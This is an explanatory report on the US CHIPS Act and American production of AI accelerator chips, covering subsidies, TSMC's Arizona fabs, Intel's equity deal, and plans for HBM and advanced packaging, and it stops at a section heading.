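# The CHIPS Act and the US supply of chips for frontier AI

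## How an AI chip is made and what the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises the building of semiconductor plants in the United States. President Joe Biden signed it in August 2022, after a chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic and amid worry in Congress about competition from China. By then, the US share of the world's chip-making capacity had fallen to about 10%, from around 37% in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Much of the capacity added in those decades was in Taiwan and South Korea.

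The CHIPS Act passed before ChatGPT existed. AI has since become central to the debate about chips, because companies train and run their most capable models (frontier models) on AI accelerators, processors built for that work. The supply of accelerators limits compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Supporters of onshoring (moving production into the country that uses the product) argue that American plants would protect this supply if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan, and would help the United States compete with China in AI. Some add that domestic plants would make compute governance (using control over AI chips to monitor or limit AI development) easier. These arguments all depend on which parts of an accelerator the Act funds.

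### From design to server

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the Blackwell family of accelerators, which it announced in 2024, but owns no factory that makes them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the finished design to a manufacturer. The United States led in chip design in 2022 and still does. The Congressional Research Service also lists chipmaking equipment among American strengths, although the most advanced machines for printing circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML.

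TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, produces Blackwell's processors in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, each 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive material, project a circuit pattern onto it, and etch away or deposit material along the pattern. They repeat this cycle for dozens of layers over several months. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, each of them one chip. Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data. The B200, a type of Blackwell accelerator, has two large logic dies that work together as a single processor with 208 billion transistors.

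TSMC sells its manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, which are named, from oldest to newest, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. The numbers once referred to transistor size and are now only labels, but each new node fits more transistors into the same area or uses less power. Blackwell uses a version of N4. In 2022 only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung made chips of that generation in volume. TSMC made most of them, and did so in Taiwan. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the subsidies, puts the US share of advanced logic capacity that year at virtually nil.

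The logic dies need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory that a laptop uses. Thousands of vertical wires through the silicon connect the dies, and the stack sits right beside the processor. A B200 has eight stacks. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, made nearly all the world's HBM in 2022. Micron, the only American producer, had a small share.

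The next step is advanced packaging, which joins several dies and memory stacks closely enough to work as one chip. TSMC's method for Nvidia's data-centre accelerators is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC sets the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Engineers test the parts before and after packaging, since one faulty die can ruin an assembly full of expensive memory. TSMC did almost all of this work in Taiwan in 2022, so a logic die made elsewhere would still have had to be shipped there to become an Nvidia accelerator.

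In the last step, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and install them in servers with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 Blackwell accelerators. When the Act passed, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta dominated this business, with factories in Taiwan, China and Mexico. The CHIPS incentives are for semiconductor plants and their suppliers, so they don't cover server assembly.

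### The Act's tools

Congress gave the Department of Commerce $50 billion, of which $39 billion was for plants and $11 billion for research. Most of the plant money is direct funding, mainly grants, which Commerce pays as companies meet agreed milestones. Commerce may also use up to $6 billion of the plant money to back up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. Under a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the company defaults. In 2024 Congress moved $3.5 billion of the plant money to the Secure Enclave, a separate programme to supply advanced chips to the military and intelligence agencies, leaving $35.5 billion for commercial plants. Foreign companies can apply if they spend the money on facilities in the United States. Recipients accept limits on their expansion in China.

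The statute sets two priorities for choosing recipients, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. Recipients should address "gaps and vulnerabilities in the domestic supply chain", and do so "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes". They should also provide "a secure supply of semiconductors" for purposes that include "national security, manufacturing, critical infrastructure, and technology leadership". An AI accelerator fits easily under technology leadership, but so do many other products, and the call for a diverse range of nodes discourages concentrating on one product. Commerce has accordingly funded Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, whose chips go into cars and industrial machines, as well as the makers of the most advanced processors.

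The investment tax credit lets a company that builds a chip plant, or a plant for chip-making equipment, subtract a percentage of its qualifying spending from its tax bill. Any eligible company can claim it without being selected by Commerce, and there is no cap on the total. Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains that construction must begin by 31 December 2026 to qualify, and that the 35% rate applies to property that enters service after 31 December 2025. A plant that broke ground in 2024 and opens in 2028 therefore gets the higher rate, while one that breaks ground in January 2027 gets no credit.

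For a large plant the credit is worth far more than the grant. Samsung's award for its Texas fabs comes to 12.8% of a planned investment of $37 billion, and the awards to TSMC and Micron are now below 4% of theirs. A credit of 35% exceeds those shares even if a good part of a plant's cost does not qualify. ITIF, writing before Congress raised the rate, already considered the credit more important than the Act's $39 billion for grants and loans. (Commerce took the expected credit into account when it set the size of each grant.)

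Nobody outside the government can say how much of the credit supports AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, says taxpayer confidentiality hides the amounts and recipients of credits that any qualifying company can claim. Hodge (2022), in *Chips Are Down in Semiconductor Tax World*, criticized the credit's expected cost, which was $24 billion when the Senate passed the bill. That figure now looks low. At a 35% rate, $100 billion of qualifying construction would cost the Treasury $35 billion. Companies have announced plans for more than $825 billion, though they will not build all of it and not all of it would qualify.

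### From preliminary terms to payment

Grants are easier to track. A company applies, and if Commerce thinks it reasonably likely to succeed, the two sign a preliminary memorandum of terms, which does not guarantee an award. Commerce then examines the company's plans and finances, negotiates final terms and announces an award. Polar Semiconductor received the first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the Act became law. Samsung signed its preliminary terms in April 2024 and received its final award, of about $4.7 billion, that December. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies with preliminary terms and no final award. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received their final awards by mid-July.

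A final award is a promise to pay the company each time it proves that it has met a milestone. Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, describes three kinds of date in the contracts. There is no penalty for missing the first, the anticipated completion date, but a company that misses the later due date loses the payment. If the whole project is unfinished at the clawback date, Commerce may demand back what it has paid. The parties can also renegotiate. One recipient delayed two projects by two years so that it could add a third in a place where it could start sooner.

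By mid-July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89% of the money available. It had also awarded $6.8 billion in loans to three companies. GAO found that Commerce had paid out only $13.1 billion by April 2026, about 42% of the direct funding awarded at that point. Of that, $7.865 billion went to Intel, on terms that no other company has. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of what Commerce had awarded them.

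The programme pays slowly mostly by design, since fabs take years to build and the last project is not due to finish until 2033. Eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. Of the 125 milestones still in progress, nine were past their anticipated dates, but none was past its due date.

According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59% of the $30.7 billion that Commerce had awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge logic, 20% for leading-edge memory, and another 10% for older kinds of chip. That is roughly $18 billion for the kind of fab that could make an accelerator's processors and $6 billion for advanced memory. Neither sum measures spending on AI, because a leading-edge fab makes processors for phones and laptops with the same machines, and leading-edge memory includes much besides HBM. None of the nine projects that Commerce has added since then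 will make logic dies, HBM or packaging for accelerators. They include rare-earth mining and magnets, a metal refinery, and chips that control electric power.

### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

Intel, the largest American maker of processors, won its $7.865 billion in November 2024 for six projects. President Donald Trump, whose administration inherited the grants, told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the Act. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that awards of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. In August 2025 the government and Intel agreed to turn the subsidy into a purchase of shares. The government would promptly pay the $5.7 billion still owed from the plant award and would pay $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave on that programme's own terms. In return for the total of $8.9 billion, it received 9.9% of the company. It can buy another 5%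 at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief described this term as a deterrent to selling the fabs.

In exchange, Commerce deleted every milestone that Intel had not yet met. The new contract treats the projects as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six projects complete on the day it amended the award. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. One fab in Intel's building programme, in New Albany, Ohio, was still under construction in June 2026, and Intel had delayed its opening from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand.

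The deal has done very well as an investment. GAO valued the shares at about $44.6 billion in July 2026, five times their value at the time of the agreement. The deal is harder to defend as industrial policy, because a milestone contract ties public money to a working plant, while a shareholder profits whenever the company prospers, even if it does so by building less. The government gained leverage over who owns Intel's fabs but gave up the contractual means of making sure that Intel finishes them.

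### The research money

Congress provided $11 billion for research, and Commerce has cancelled awards worth about $7.8 billion of it. Nearly all of that, $7.4 billion, was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national centre with shared laboratories and prototyping facilities for companies and universities. Commerce voided the award in August 2025, after the Justice Department reversed its earlier advice and said that officials had lacked the legal authority to create Natcast. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but not $64.1 million in closing costs.

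GAO puts total spending on the research programmes at $506.8 million, about 5% of the appropriation. Since September 2025 Commerce has invited proposals under a new notice. Unlike the statute's priorities for plants, the notice singles out AI, along with quantum technology and biotechnology. Commerce has made three awards totalling $900 million in return for equity, the largest of them $500 million to SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI to look for new chip-making materials. In July 2026 it announced preliminary awards of $874 million for what it calls the compute supply chain. GAO criticised Commerce for scrapping the old programme before it had a plan to meet the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one.

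### Deadlines at the end of 2026

The Act's last instalment of plant funding was for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Companies with awards can still collect payments as they reach their milestones, but Congress would have to appropriate more money for another round of grants on the same scale. In July the Congressional Research Service described a new appropriation as an option still open to Congress. Lawmakers have since had to turn to funding the government itself, and *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the session after the November elections, gives 11 December as the deadline.

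The tax credit has more momentum. Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, committed in August to extending it. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host Samsung's and TSMC's American fabs, introduced a bill to extend the construction deadline by five years. The bill went to the Finance Committee, and Congress had not passed it by 27 November, when the South Korean article *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026) described the campaign behind it. In the article, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States while the credit makes building affordable, so one cannot replace the other.

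Opponents say the credit subsidises an industry that hardly needs the help. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, urges Congress to let the credit lapse on schedule as the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres and the AI buildout. OpenAI gave that view some support in October 2025, when it asked the government to extend the credit to the rest of AI's infrastructure, from data centres to parts for the power grid. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) attacked the request. The Cornyn–Kelly bill may still pass as part of a year-end tax deal, which WilmerHale thought possible but dependent on scarce floor time. If it does not pass before 2027, companies that have already broken ground will keep their credit, but those still choosing a site will have to plan without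 one.

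## Logic wafers: Nvidia chips from TSMC's Arizona plant

TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix, Arizona, on 4 December 2026, 27 days before the tax credit's deadline for starting construction. Its first fab there makes logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC also has the largest CHIPS Act award, counting loans, so Phoenix is the obvious place to look for the Act's effect on AI chips.

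### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for its first advanced American plant and planned to spend $12 billion. In December 2022, four months after President Biden signed the Act, TSMC raised the figure to about $40 billion for two fabs (TSMC, 2022). It expected the first fab to start making N4 chips in 2024 and the second to start making 3-nanometre (N3) chips in 2026.

TSMC officially pushed back the dates for both fabs. In July 2023 it delayed the first fab to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install chip-making equipment. It wanted to bring specialists from Taiwan, but Arizona's building unions objected. The two sides settled that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme and the unions accepted some workers from abroad. In January 2024 TSMC delayed the second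 fab by at least a year, partly blaming uncertainty over its CHIPS Act funding.

Commerce and TSMC signed preliminary terms in April 2024, when TSMC expanded its plan to three fabs and $65 billion. The final award, made in November, provided $6.6 billion in direct funding and up to about $5 billion in loans. By the end of the year the first fab was producing N4 chips in volume, ahead of the revised schedule.

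The plan has since quadrupled without any addition to the grant. TSMC pledged another $100 billion in March 2025 and again in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. At the December ceremony, President Trump put the total at $365 billion after TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had used $265 billion in his own speech until Trump leaned over and corrected him (黃, *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, 2026). TSMC then explained that Wei meant the July pledge, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but the White House stood by the larger number.

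Most of the $265 billion is for buildings that do not exist yet.

| Part of the site | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (N4) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (N3) | Building complete, equipment going in | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab (N2 and A16) | Under construction since April 2025 | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth and fifth fabs | Early construction | No date announced for the fifth |
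| Sixth fab and four later facilities | Pledged | Depends on demand |

A fab's building can be finished long before the fab ships chips. Builders completed the second fab's structure in 2025, but TSMC still has to install the equipment and get the line to make working chips consistently, and each customer must test its own designs on it, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains. TSMC gave its current target on its October 2026 earnings call, which the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn transcribed. Equipment should start to arrive at the third fab in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC had begun only initial work on the fourth by April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

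The latest $100 billion has no timetable. TSMC said in July that the timing depended on the market and on customers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* gives a much-quoted projection that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in Arizona once the company completes its announced fabs, but it gives no year. The other 70% or so would be elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan. Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six in all other countries.

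### What the first fab makes

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix in October 2025 to sign the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presented the wafer as a sign that Blackwell had reached volume production there. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the fab produced some of its first dies for the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, in July 2026. TSMC still had to fly those dies to Taiwan for packaging.

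N4 was already two generations behind TSMC's newest process when Huang signed the wafer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC’s Arizona fab* (2025). Nvidia designed Blackwell for a version of N4, so the lag does not affect it, but the processor dies in its successor, Rubin, use N3. Arizona cannot make N3 dies until the second fab opens, so for most of 2027 Nvidia's newest accelerators will depend on Taiwan for both their dies and their packaging.

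Nvidia also has to share the fab with other companies. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. AMD has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server chips on the Phoenix line and plans to make the sixth generation there on a 2-nanometre process. AMD competes with Nvidia in accelerators, but EPYC chips are general-purpose processors.

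### How many accelerators could Arizona supply?

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the number of Blackwell dies that come out of Phoenix, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Engineers estimate the number of whole dies on a wafer with this formula, in which d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A wafer is 300 mm across, and a Blackwell die probably measures about 800 mm², close to the maximum of 858 mm² that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. The formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or 64 whole dies. Each accelerator needs two, so a wafer yields 32 accelerators before defects. If the die filled the full 858 mm², a wafer would yield 29, so the uncertainty about die size makes little difference.

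The number of wafers is harder to determine because TSMC's promise of "tens of thousands" a month covers the whole campus. The assumption here is 20,000 a month for the first fab, the capacity TSMC planned for it in 2020.

Apple's order gives a rough idea of how many of these wafers are left for Nvidia. If an average Apple chip measures 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, the same formula gives 640 chips per wafer. A hundred million chips would then take some 156,000 wafers a year, or 13,000 a month. The true figure could be lower, because watch chips are smaller, or higher, because some dies fail. At 13,000 a month, about 7,000 wafers would remain for everyone else, including Nvidia. If Nvidia gets 5,000 of them and 70% of its dies work, each wafer would yield enough dies for 22 accelerators. Arizona would then supply the dies for 110,000 accelerators a month, or 1.3 million a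 year.

For comparison, Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, as it calls its accelerators, in four quarters. Nvidia had by then begun to count each die as a GPU, so this may mean only 3 million complete accelerators. Arizona's 1.3 million would be between 22% and 44% of that year's shipments, and a smaller share of today's, since Nvidia has kept growing.

This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measure of actual output. It scales with Nvidia's wafer allocation, which is a guess. An allocation of 1,000 wafers a month would mean about 260,000 accelerators a year. Actual production may well have started even lower. At the October 2025 event, TSMC's head of North America, David Keller, spoke of "thousands" of Blackwell chips, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona celebrates Blackwell production with NVIDIA CEO*.

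By this calculation, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need around 4,500 wafers, less than a quarter of one month's production at the assumed rate. One American fab could therefore make the Blackwell dies for several very large training clusters a year, if Nvidia and TSMC chose to use it that way and could package the dies. TSMC has talked of a much larger site. It calls the full Arizona plan a "gigafab" cluster, a term for sites that make more than 100,000 wafers a month, as SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* explains.

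### Costs compared with Taiwan

Early doubts about TSMC's Arizona plant were partly about whether American workers could match Taiwan's yields, the share of dies that work. The City of Phoenix describes the plant's N4 yields as comparable to Taiwan's. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in the state.

TSMC's newer fabs abroad reduced its gross margin by one to two percentage points in 2025, and the company expected the reduction to grow to three or four points later, according to VectorShift's summary of its October 2025 earnings call. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reported that the Arizona plant's profits fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million) in the third. By July 2026, Chen wrote, the first fab was contributing to profits again, but the second will bring heavy depreciation before it earns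 much.

TSMC can afford the extra cost of Arizona. Its gross margin was 66% in the third quarter of 2026, and because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, it can pass some of that cost on to customers. A company with thinner margins would find Arizona much harder to justify, and TSMC might too if the AI boom ended.

### How much did the subsidy cause?

TSMC's $6.6 billion of direct funding is 10% of the $65 billion plan it was meant to support and 2.5% of the $265 billion plan. It is less than a third of the $22 billion that TSMC earned in the second quarter of 2026. Based on those figures, the grant looks too small to have had much effect.

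If four-fifths of the $65 billion qualified for the tax credit at the 35% rate, the credit would be worth about $18 billion, nearly three times the grant. The true figure is a little lower because the first fab opened while the rate was 25%. Together, the grant and the credit would cover more than a third of the cost of the first three fabs. TSMC gets no new grant for the later fabs, but on the same assumption the credit would cover 28% of the cost of each one it starts before the deadline. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab just before the deadline, which is consistent with that incentive, though it also had customer demand to meet.

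The order of events suggests that the Act mattered most for TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs. TSMC picked Phoenix in 2020, before Congress had authorised any grants for fabs. It announced the second fab four months after the Act became law, and the third alongside its preliminary award. TSMC partly blamed the second fab's delay on doubts about federal funding, which suggests that it was counting on the money, although a company negotiating a grant has a strong incentive to say this.

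Companies can respond to a subsidy before it becomes law, which complicates any argument based on dates. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) looked for this effect in hiring by comparing 149 counties that already had semiconductor facilities with 752 high-tech counties that had none. Chip employment in the first group began to climb in mid-2021, when the Senate took up a forerunner of the Act, and levelled off around the time Biden signed the final version. They attribute about 15,000 chip jobs nationwide to the legislation and conclude that companies hired in anticipation of the money. Investors seem to have reacted early too. Chip companies' shares rose more than usual on the day senators introduced the forerunner and barely moved when the Act passed, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026).

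Chodorow-Reich (2025), commenting on an earlier version of the study, doubted that the Act explained all of the rise in chip employment. The comparison counties initially had almost no chip workers, so they are a poor guide to how many workers chipmakers would have hired without the Act. The world was also short of chips in 2021, and chip employment in Germany rose at about the same time as in the United States, at least after he adjusted the German figures for factories that had changed industry categories. He allowed that the shortage may have created the need for new capacity somewhere and the promised subsidy may have brought it to the United States.

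Jobs are a poor measure of chip production because fabs need a lot of machinery and few people. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, by Wu and Liu, found large gains in overall employment in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, but no measurable net change in semiconductor manufacturing jobs, because cuts at older plants offset hiring at new ones.

Tariffs are the main rival explanation for the extra $200 billion that TSMC has pledged since 2025. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that tariffs were a better incentive than grants, and TSMC made the first of its two $100 billion pledges the same month. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal that cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods. In return Taiwan promised $250 billion of direct investment by its companies, including TSMC's spending, and another $250 billion to bring more of the chip supply chain to America. According to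 Commerce, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States can import chips equal to 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying national-security tariffs, and 1.5 times once the fab is complete. Building more in Arizona therefore lets TSMC ship more chips from Taiwan free of those tariffs. NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the CHIPS programme, credits the deal for TSMC's second pledge, made in July 2026.

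In the same announcement Wei credited "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". Both sides have an interest in their version, since officials want to show that their deal worked and a company chairman would rather tell shareholders about customers than about political pressure. The earlier schedule for the second fab is better evidence that demand mattered. Wei said in January that American clients had urged TSMC to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), and newspapers had reported the new date in December 2025, before the trade deal. TSMC did not receive a larger award for moving the date forward.

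TSMC needs more fabs to meet demand, but its Arizona fabs earn less than they would in Taiwan, so demand alone doesn't explain why it builds them there. The grant and the tax credit are the most likely reasons for the second and third fabs. The later ones probably reflect a mixture of the credit, the tariffs and customers' desire for a source outside Taiwan, and nobody has yet found a way to separate the effects of the three. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who made the original award, has said she is glad that the Trump administration chose to build on the Act instead of repealing it.

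## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A Blackwell die made in Phoenix has to be connected to a second die and eight stacks of HBM in a package before it can be used, and as of December 2026 TSMC still does this packaging in Taiwan. Companies are building plants in Indiana and Arizona to do more of this work in the United States, some of them with CHIPS Act grants, but none expects to start production before 2028.

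### How DRAM dies become an HBM stack

HBM begins as DRAM wafers, which SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs. After building the memory circuits, they etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper to form each die's vertical wires. They grind down the back of the wafer until it is less than a twentieth of a millimetre thick and the copper shows through, then add tiny solder bumps where the wires come out.

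Machines cut the wafer into dies and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, which passes signals between the memory and the processor. Heat joins the bumps that connect the dies, and resin fills the gaps between them. The manufacturer tests the stack before selling it.

One bad layer can ruin a memory stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, a stack of 12 has an 89% chance of working (0.99¹²), and a stack of 16 has an 85% chance. The upgraded Blackwell in Nvidia's GB300 has eight stacks of 12, so each accelerator contains 96 DRAM dies alongside its two logic dies.

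### How CoWoS joins memory to processor

CoWoS has two main steps, which companies can carry out in different plants. In the chip-on-wafer step, TSMC solders the processor dies and HBM stacks onto a wafer-sized carrier, fills the gaps with resin and cuts the carrier into modules, each with the silicon for one accelerator.

In the on-substrate step, a packaging company mounts each module on a substrate, a small layered board, then adds a metal lid and tests the accelerator.

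Blackwell modules are so large that a carrier wafer holds only about 15 of them. Packaging 110,000 accelerators a month, the upper estimate of what Arizona's logic dies could supply, would therefore take more than 7,000 carrier wafers a month, compared with the 5,000 wafers that supplied the logic dies.

The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging (TweakTown, *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*). James (2026) reported in July that Blackwell packaging was still offshore (*Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). Wafers almost certainly still had to be sent abroad in December, because TSMC had only begun early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant that year and Amkor, its American partner, had not finished its own.

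Flying wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging adds little to the cost. A wafer weighs about 125 grams and carries the dies for roughly 20 accelerators, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Packaging in Arizona would save some time, but TSMC's main reasons for doing it are probably its customers' wishes and political pressure.

### Korean memory wafers in Indiana

SK hynix broke ground on an HBM plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, on 27 August 2026. Commerce has awarded the company up to $958 million ($458 million in direct funding and $500 million in loans) towards the project, which will cost more than $4 billion. SK hynix expects to finish the cleanroom by October 2028 and begin mass production in the second half of 2029, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026). When it announced the plant in 2024, it was aiming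 to begin production in 2028.

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, calls the HBM planned for its Indiana plant the first "Made in USA" HBM. According to Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동*, SK hynix will make the DRAM wafers in South Korea and ship them to Indiana, where it will stack, package and test the dies for American customers. Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*, describes the site as one that will package HBM but not make it. The stacks may also need base dies from Taiwan, since SK hynix turned to TSMC for these with HBM4, the current generation.

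Indiana could still be a large source of stacks. Kwon gives its capacity as several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year. If an HBM die measures 140 mm², the dies-per-wafer formula used for Blackwell gives 448 dies per wafer. If the plant processes 300,000 wafers a year and 60% of the dies end up in working stacks of 12, it would produce 6.7 million stacks, enough for 840,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Stacks of 16 would reduce that to 630,000 accelerators. These figures rest on guesses about die size and yield, but they suggest that Indiana could supply the HBM for a substantial share of the accelerators whose logic dies come from Arizona.

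Samsung, the other South Korean producer, once planned to package HBM in Taylor, Texas. Its preliminary CHIPS Act terms of April 2024 included a plant for that purpose, but the final award did not.

### Micron's American DRAM

Micron's plans are nearly the reverse of SK hynix's. It is building fabs to make DRAM in the United States, but does not appear to have announced when or where in the country it will turn that DRAM into HBM. The Commerce Department has awarded Micron $6.44 billion in direct funding for projects in Idaho, New York and Virginia, including $275 million added after the company increased its planned investment. By July 2026, Micron planned to spend more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035, with a long-term goal of making 40% of its DRAM there, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026).

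The first new DRAM should come from Boise, Idaho. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers from its new fab there in mid-2027, and it plans to open a second by the end of 2028. Its older plant in Manassas, Virginia, mostly serves customers such as carmakers and defence contractors, who need the same memory chips for many years.

In November 2025, Micron postponed the opening of its first fab in Clay, near Syracuse, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. The Congressional Research Service discusses this delay among those linked to labour shortages. Chen reported in July 2026 that Micron had broken ground there ahead of schedule, but the latest opening date on record is still 2030.

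In June 2025 Micron promised to bring HBM packaging to the United States. At the time it made the DRAM for its HBM in Taiwan and Japan and did most of the stacking in Taiwan. It was also building a packaging plant in Singapore. Until Micron opens a US packaging plant, HBM dies from Boise will have to go to Asia for stacking, much as Blackwell dies from Phoenix go to Taiwan for CoWoS.

### Packaging plants in Arizona

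Packaging has been a small part of the CHIPS programme. Of the 49 projects that Commerce had funded by mid-July 2026, 33 make chips and only nine assemble, test or package them, according to GAO. The tax credit also covers packaging plants. If four-fifths of SK hynix's $4 billion investment qualifies, the credit will be worth about $1.1 billion, more than twice the company's grant.

NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* lists an award of up to $407 million to Amkor, an American company that packages other firms' chips, for a plant in Peoria, near Phoenix. Amkor originally planned to start production in 2027. It now expects to finish construction by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to the trade site SemiMedia. The later date is for a much bigger plant, because Amkor has moved to a larger site and raised its planned investment from about $2 billion to $7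 billion.

Amkor may not be able to finish Nvidia's accelerators alone. It signed a memorandum with TSMC in October 2024 to provide CoWoS and another TSMC packaging method in Arizona, according to TrendForce (2025). But TrendForce also cited a Taiwanese press report that TSMC would keep the chip-on-wafer step and leave only the on-substrate step to Amkor. If that is right, Amkor's plant will depend on modules from Taiwan until TSMC can make them in Arizona.

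TSMC has planned two packaging plants in Phoenix since March 2025, and in July 2026 it promised more. In 2025 the Taiwanese press expected production by 2028, according to DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*. The first plant would do the chip-on-wafer step and stack logic dies on top of each other. The second would use a newer method, with a rectangular panel instead of a round carrier wafer. NIST lists no packaging plant under TSMC's CHIPS award.

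TSMC then looked for a faster way to start. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) reported that the company would probably use land reserved for its sixth fab, which could let it start installing equipment by the end of 2027. In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said TSMC still aimed to offer CoWoS in Arizona "before 2029", according to Phoenix Business Journal. That is TSMC's most recent public target. At the December groundbreaking, TSMC promised on-site packaging but gave no date and named no products, as GeekRadar noted.

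Nvidia will also have to share these lines. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said at the time of the groundbreaking that AMD hoped to be among the first users of TSMC's advanced packaging in Arizona, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

### Intel's packaging lines

Intel opened an advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024, and its original CHIPS award included about $500 million for its projects in that state. EMIB, Intel's main alternative to CoWoS, connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it needs no large carrier. Intel has used EMIB to attach HBM to several of its own processors.

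Neither Intel nor its customers appear to have announced a current AI accelerator whose HBM is attached in New Mexico. Nvidia designed the connections on its Blackwell dies for CoWoS, so it would have to redesign the package and test it again before Intel could assemble it there. But a company that designed an accelerator for EMIB from the start could have Intel package it in the United States before Amkor or TSMC opens a packaging plant there.

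### Expansion in Chiayi

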